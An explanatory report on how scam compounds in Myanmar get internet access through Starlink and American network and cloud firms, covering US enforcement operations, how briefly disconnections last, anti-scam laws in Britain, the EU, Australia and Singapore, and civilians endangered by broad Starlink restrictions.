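Erin West, then a prosecutor in California, warned Starlink in July 2024 that crime syndicates were using its dishes, but got no reply. A year later Senator Maggie Hassan sent 11 questions to Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX. The congressional committee on which Hassan is the senior Democrat then opened an investigation and can make Musk testify.

On 21 October 2025 SpaceX announced that it had disabled more than 2,500 kits near suspected compounds in Myanmar. Soldiers had just found 30 sets of Starlink equipment in a raid on KK Park. Residents had noticed connections failing since 16 October, four days before the government announced the raid, according to Independent Mon News Agency's *Residents along Thai-Myanmar border face renewed internet blackouts*. Some said SpaceX had suspended their accounts after emailing them about verification checks. Pressure from Congress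 is therefore a likelier cause of the shutdown than the raid.

SpaceX reportedly missed some dishes at KK Park and another compound, Deko Park. In November the US Justice Department issued seizure warrants for terminals at several sites. Even so, the Associated Press found that at least 13 of the 25 newer compounds in Myanmar had devices that connected through Starlink between 1 March and 1 June 2026. The sample was partial, so the actual number may be higher.

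SpaceX then made a much broader change, and on 2 July 2026 it began restricting terminals used outside their home country for longer than their plans allowed, according to Burma News International's *Users Along Thailand-Myanmar Border Fear Isolation as SpaceX Restricts Starlink Internet Access*. From 17 August, a roaming terminal would work abroad for only 30 days in a row unless its owner bought a more expensive plan or registered it locally, according to EU SEE's *SpaceX enforces stricter Starlink Roam policies, triggering widespread internet disruptions*. Owners in Myanmar can't register locally because the country hasn't licensed Starlink.

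SpaceX said the restrictions enforced its service plans. Experts in the border area suspected two other reasons, the scam industry's use of Starlink and lobbying by the junta, which wants to cut off the resistance. SpaceX has not confirmed either.

The restrictions did affect scam crews. Operators in the hills south of Myawaddy had been paying 100,000 to 300,000 baht ($3,000 to $9,000) for terminals that normally cost about 30,000 baht. Burma News International's *Border Scam Centers Switch to Cable Internet as Starlink Signal Fails* cites local sources who said that by mid-August the operators had given up on Starlink and were using fibre-optic cables from Myawaddy. A resident said a paid-up Starlink connection could "barely support two phones". The cables pass through the village where the militia that protects the compounds has its headquarters. Some local people think they also cross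 Thai territory, but the outlet couldn't verify that.

So these operators had moved from a supplier that American authorities can reach to one on a militia's land. The Fulcrum analysis predicted such a switch. It added that syndicates could also afford Starlink's more expensive plans, and those that had moved inland could use Myanmar's own networks.

Black-market prices would hardly have deterred the scam compounds. One terminal can serve about 100 people, and at USIP's rate of $350 a day each, 100 scammers bring in $35,000 a day. A $9,000 terminal costs about a quarter of that. The same terminal would cost a village as much as 75 months of service at the usual $120 a month.

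### What the phones at four compounds showed

Starlink connects a compound to the internet, but the messages then pass through other companies' networks. To identify those companies, the Associated Press looked up who held the internet (IP) address in each of 202,013 connections from devices at four compounds: KK Park, Tai Chang, Deko Park and the newer site near Hpakalu. The records come from the same IJM advertising data that showed phones moving from KK Park to Hpakalu, and cover several periods between February 2025 and January 2026.

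Companies registered in the United States carried one in five of these connections, or about 40,000. According to the Associated Press, that was far more than companies from any other country outside the region. The American firms included Cogent Communications, AT&T, Oracle and DigitalOcean. Finland's UpCloud and Canada's GlobalTeleHost had servers in the United States that handled high-risk traffic from the compounds.

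The data misses phones that don't share their location and may include some advertising fraud. One phone can also produce many records, so the number of connections isn't a count of workers or victims.

Oracle, DigitalOcean and UpCloud rent out servers and don't sell home internet in Myanmar, so their presence in the data hints at how scammers may be using American networks. The VPNs that scam workers use may have been running on those servers, or scammers may have been hosting fake investment sites there or passing data through. The reporters said they couldn't tell from the data which of these was happening. If VPNs explain much of the fifth, the American company may be two or three steps away from the compound and deal only with a VPN seller.

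All the network companies told the Associated Press that they can't see the content they carry or what users do online. This is largely true because most internet traffic is encrypted. But a carrier can see which addresses exchange data, when and how much, and a company that rents out a server knows who pays for it. The companies said they act on valid abuse reports, and Oracle and UpCloud said they were following up on the information the reporters had shared.

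Carriers could also consult the public blacklists that the reporters used. Being listed indicates a risk of fraud but doesn't prove it, and thousands of honest people may share a VPN's address with a few scammers. A carrier that blocked every suspicious address would cut off those honest users too. Starlink can act more precisely, because it can disable the dishes at a known compound without looking at anyone's messages.

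### The Strike Force and Operation Blackout

Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in Washington, set up the Scam Center Strike Force in November 2025. It has brought charges, frozen cryptocurrency and seized 503 scam websites, according to the U.S. Justice Department. It worked with technology companies and the Thai police on Disruption Week, a four-day operation in May 2026. The IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results* (2026) stressed that the companies' action was voluntary and called the event the first of its kind. Meta, however, told Fox News that this was the company's third joint operation with the Strike Force since December.

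Meta removed about 1.4 million accounts, pages and groups from Facebook and Instagram. WebWire's *Leading Tech Companies and Law Enforcement Join Forces* reports that 20,000 Microsoft accounts and thousands of Starlink kits were also taken out of use. Coinbase froze more than $3 million, Thai police arrested 63 people, and companies shut down servers that scammers had been using. The authorities also identified dozens of compounds they hadn't known about. Identifying these compounds may have a more lasting effect than removing accounts, because a crew can buy new accounts more easily than it can hide a known site.

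The latest operation, in Bangkok, was the third major one in a campaign called Operation Blackout. It ended in early December 2026 with 54 arrests in Thailand and Taiwan and $8.6 million frozen, according to *Coordinated scam center compound crackdown in Asia nets arrests, IP address disconnections* (Starks, 2026). Meta deactivated 200,000 accounts. FBI director Kash Patel said internet disruptions had "significantly impacted" 45 scam centres, but Starks doesn't define the phrase.

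The security firm Silent Push said the companies had disrupted 2,874 priority IP addresses. It counted a 46% fall in active addresses across 4,036 domains (website names) over the operation and the weeks before it. A domain's owner can move it to a new address by changing one record, which takes minutes if a spare server is ready. The firm's Michael Sweeney said the aim was "stickier" results and that scammers were "running out of providers to leverage". Another count of the same domains a month or two later would test whether the disruption lasted and whether scammers were running out of providers.

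### How long a disconnection lasts

Neither the Strike Force nor the companies have published figures on how long disconnections last, but reports of what crews used afterwards suggest that the effect of disconnection is limited.

| Disconnection | Next link observed | Longest likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| Thai cuts, February 2025 | 2,492 Starlink connections at eight compounds in April | About two months |
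| 2,500 Starlink kits, October 2025 | Starlink at 13 newer compounds from March 2026 | About five months |
| Starlink restrictions, July 2026 | Fibre cables south of Myawaddy by mid-August | About six weeks |

The real gaps were probably much shorter, because these dates show when somebody noticed the new link. Crews already had Starlink when Thailand cut its cables. The second row also compares different sites, so some operators may never have lost their connection.

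An operator loses revenue only while a crew is offline. In the earlier invented example, the haven site expected $18 million in revenue, after allowing for the risk of closure, and $13 million in profit. If three operations a year each took it offline for a week, it would lose about 6% of that revenue and still make $12 million in profit. It would make an annual loss only if it were offline for more than about 264 days. These estimates assume that all revenue is lost for each day offline, but a victim who believes in the romance will often wait a few days for a reply, so the loss would probably be smaller.

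### What the law requires of suppliers

American companies chose to take part in these operations. The Associated Press reported that Britain, the European Union, Australia and Singapore have introduced rules that require companies to do more to prevent scams or face financial penalties. These rules apply mainly to companies that deal with the victim.

| Place | Who must act | Penalty or cost |
|---|---|---|
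| Britain | Social media and search services; banks and other payment firms | Fines up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue for online services; refunds to victims of up to £85,000 per claim |
| EU | Online platforms; banks, under a regulation that negotiators agreed in November 2025 | Fines up to 6% of worldwide turnover for platforms; refunds for some bank impersonation scams |
| Australia | Banks, telecoms firms and digital platforms first, once the government designates each sector | Over A$50 million, or more for firms with large turnover or gains |
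| Singapore | Banks and telecoms firms for phishing; platforms under police orders | Payouts to phishing victims; fines up to S$1 million, plus S$100,000 a day, for platforms |

Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to reduce illegal content, including fraud. Since October 2024 British payment firms have also had to refund most people tricked into sending money to a scammer, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost. But the rule covers only payments between British accounts, and only if somebody else controls the receiving account. Romance-baiting victims usually send money to their own accounts at a cryptocurrency exchange, which the rule doesn't cover.

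Singapore's payout scheme, in place since December 2024, has a similar gap because it covers phishing but not scams in which the victim chooses to pay. The country's Protection from Scams Act fits romance baiting better. It lets police order banks to restrict the account of someone who is about to send money to a scammer and won't believe the warnings.

The EU's new payment regulation would make platforms repay banks for refunds if the platforms left fraudulent content up after a warning. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act is the broadest of the four, since it requires firms to prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams of every kind. The government can later add other sectors, such as AI companies or cryptocurrency exchanges.

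None of these rules directly governs a Starlink dish in Myawaddy. Telecoms duties in Australia and Singapore protect local customers, mainly from scam calls and texts. The EU's Digital Services Act treats internet access providers as mere conduits, which aren't liable for data they only pass along, and it bars governments from making them monitor all traffic. AI companies are also mostly outside these rules. Britain's Online Safety Act covers some chatbots, such as those that let people share content with other users, but a model that translates a love letter for a worker in Poipet displays the translation only to that worker, who is outside Britain.

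Early results provide little evidence on whether the duties reduce scams. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator reported that in the refund rule's first three months, victims got back 86% of the money lost to scams it covers, but that measures compensation, not whether fewer people were scammed. In Singapore, police reported that scam losses fell by about 13% in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier. The payout scheme was new and excluded investment scams, so it probably explains little of the fall. Reported losses in Australia fell by about a quarter in 2024, before parliament passed the new law. Banks, telecoms firms and the government's anti-scam centre were already working together, which suggests that voluntary cooperation can help, though people may also have reported less.

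In its July 2026 paper on accountability, the Stimson Center calls liability for technology firms a patchwork. Governments have often left platforms and banks to regulate themselves, while companies have replied that stopping fraud is a job for the police. The Center blames weak enforcement more than missing laws, which fits kidnapping and fraud better than satellite internet. Its earlier work on Starlink noted that the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their private companies do in space but has no way to ensure that satellite operators guard against crime. The Center wants stricter licensing, checks on customers and public reports on misuse. An American licence condition would apply to SpaceX wherever its dishes are, so it could reach compounds that Thai and European rules can't.

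### Who would pay for closer monitoring

Sascha Meinrath, who teaches telecommunications at Penn State University, argues that companies have no reason to spend money on preventing scams because "right now the cost of facilitating scamming is zero". Companies do face some consequences, such as hearings, seizure warrants and bad publicity, but their record supports his main point because they acted after outside attention. SpaceX announced its first mass cut-off after Congress had begun investigating it, and OpenAI and UpCloud took action after journalists contacted them. A fine would keep up the pressure in the absence of such attention.

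Matthew Moynahan, who runs the security company GetReal Security, wants internet companies to deliver clean data as a utility delivers clean water, according to the Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026). A water company can test everything in its pipes without learning anything about its customers, but a carrier that checked all its traffic would have to read private messages, or at least record whom everyone contacts. Fines for missing scammers would also encourage companies to block too much if there were no penalty for cutting off innocent people.

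SpaceX's roaming rules show how broad blocking can endanger civilians. The junta has cut phone lines and internet in more than 40% of Myanmar's townships, and many people there use Starlink to get warnings of air strikes. *In Myanmar, civilians bear consequences of Starlink cuts* (Freeman and Aung Naing Soe, 2026) describes a resistance fighter who receives a message that a military jet has taken off and passes the warning on by walkie-talkie to loudspeakers in a village without internet. The jet can arrive within minutes. Losing one connection can therefore endanger many people who have no internet themselves.

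On 7 November 2026, gyrocopters bombed a school and houses in the village of Nyaung Pin Lay, killing 11 people, four of them children. A resident told Radio Free Asia (*No internet, no advance warning*, 2026) that resistance forces had learned of the attack and sent a warning online, but the village had no Starlink connection and didn't receive it. About a month earlier, people in another village were warned in time to leave, and nobody died. The account comes from one anonymous resident, but it shows how cutting off service can lead to the deaths of people who have nothing to do with scams.

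More than 20% of the Starlink devices in Myanmar lost service between June and October 2026, according to the rights group Athan. An estimated 13 million people use Starlink there. If each dish serves 100 people, 20% is about 26,000 dishes, ten times as many as SpaceX disabled in October 2025. The user estimate and the number of people per dish are both rough, and nobody has published how many of the dishes belonged to scammers. But the restrictions also reached Arakan, Magway and Sagaing, which Development Media Group describes as unrelated to the scam centres.

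In July 2026, 255 civil society groups asked SpaceX to target the scam syndicates instead of imposing a blanket shutdown, according to Burma News International's *255 CSOs Urge SpaceX to Spare Civilian Starlink Access in Myanmar*. SpaceX could do this by cutting off dishes at known compounds, using locations from IJM, UN researchers or the police. That wouldn't require villagers to register their names, which could be dangerous if the junta obtained the list. The Stimson Center has suggested exploring both this kind of geofencing and a halt to satellite internet, provided that neither harms others. In Myanmar, it would be very hard to impose a general halt without such harm.

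Operators could get around geofencing by putting a dish outside the fence and running a cable to it. A cut-off might also take away captives' only way to call for help, and IJM would lose some of the phone data it uses to find new compounds, so a cut-off would work best just before a raid or while rescuers were ready to help. That would require SpaceX to work continuously with the groups that track the compounds. The company did not respond to Radio Free Asia's questions about the civilians who had lost their connections.
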